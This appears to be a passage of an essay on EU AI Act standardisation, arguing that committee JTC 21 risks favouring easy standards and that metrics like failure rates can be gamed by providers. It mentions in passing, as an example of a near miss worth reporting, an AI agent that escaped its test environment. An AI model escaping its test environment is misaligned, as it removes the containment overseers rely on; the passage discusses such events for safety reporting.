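A committee that starts with easy subjects may never reach the important ones. By July 2026 JTC 21 had published a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, while its standards on cybersecurity and human oversight were still drafts. The two kinds of work may need different experts, but every standard takes up committee time for meetings, comments and votes.

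Standards can also end up measuring what is easy instead of what matters. According to the network's guidance, automating grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that the AI Act treats a system as compliant if it meets the specification, regardless of what else changed when its maker adapted it. The sample clause has this weakness, because a provider could bring the failure rate to zero by changing the software to remove nobody, which would let unlicensed applicants through. A good hiring profile would therefore require the provider to report both kinds of error.

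The hard standards depend on the easy ones. A committee will find it easier to set a limit on how often nurses are wrongly removed once 50 providers have reported their rates in the same form. Without logs, nobody can check whether those rates hold in real use.

This reply is convincing for hiring software, which makes enough mistakes to learn from. It is weaker for rare catastrophes, because nobody should wait for several of them before setting a limit. For such risks, a committee should begin by requiring developers to state thresholds in advance and to report near misses, such as an agent that escaped its test environment without doing damage.

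The committee can also protect work on the hard subjects by giving them their own experts and deadlines before it starts on the easy ones. If the annex to a standard on reporting failure rates does not list the duty to be accurate enough, the Commission can still write common specifications on that duty.
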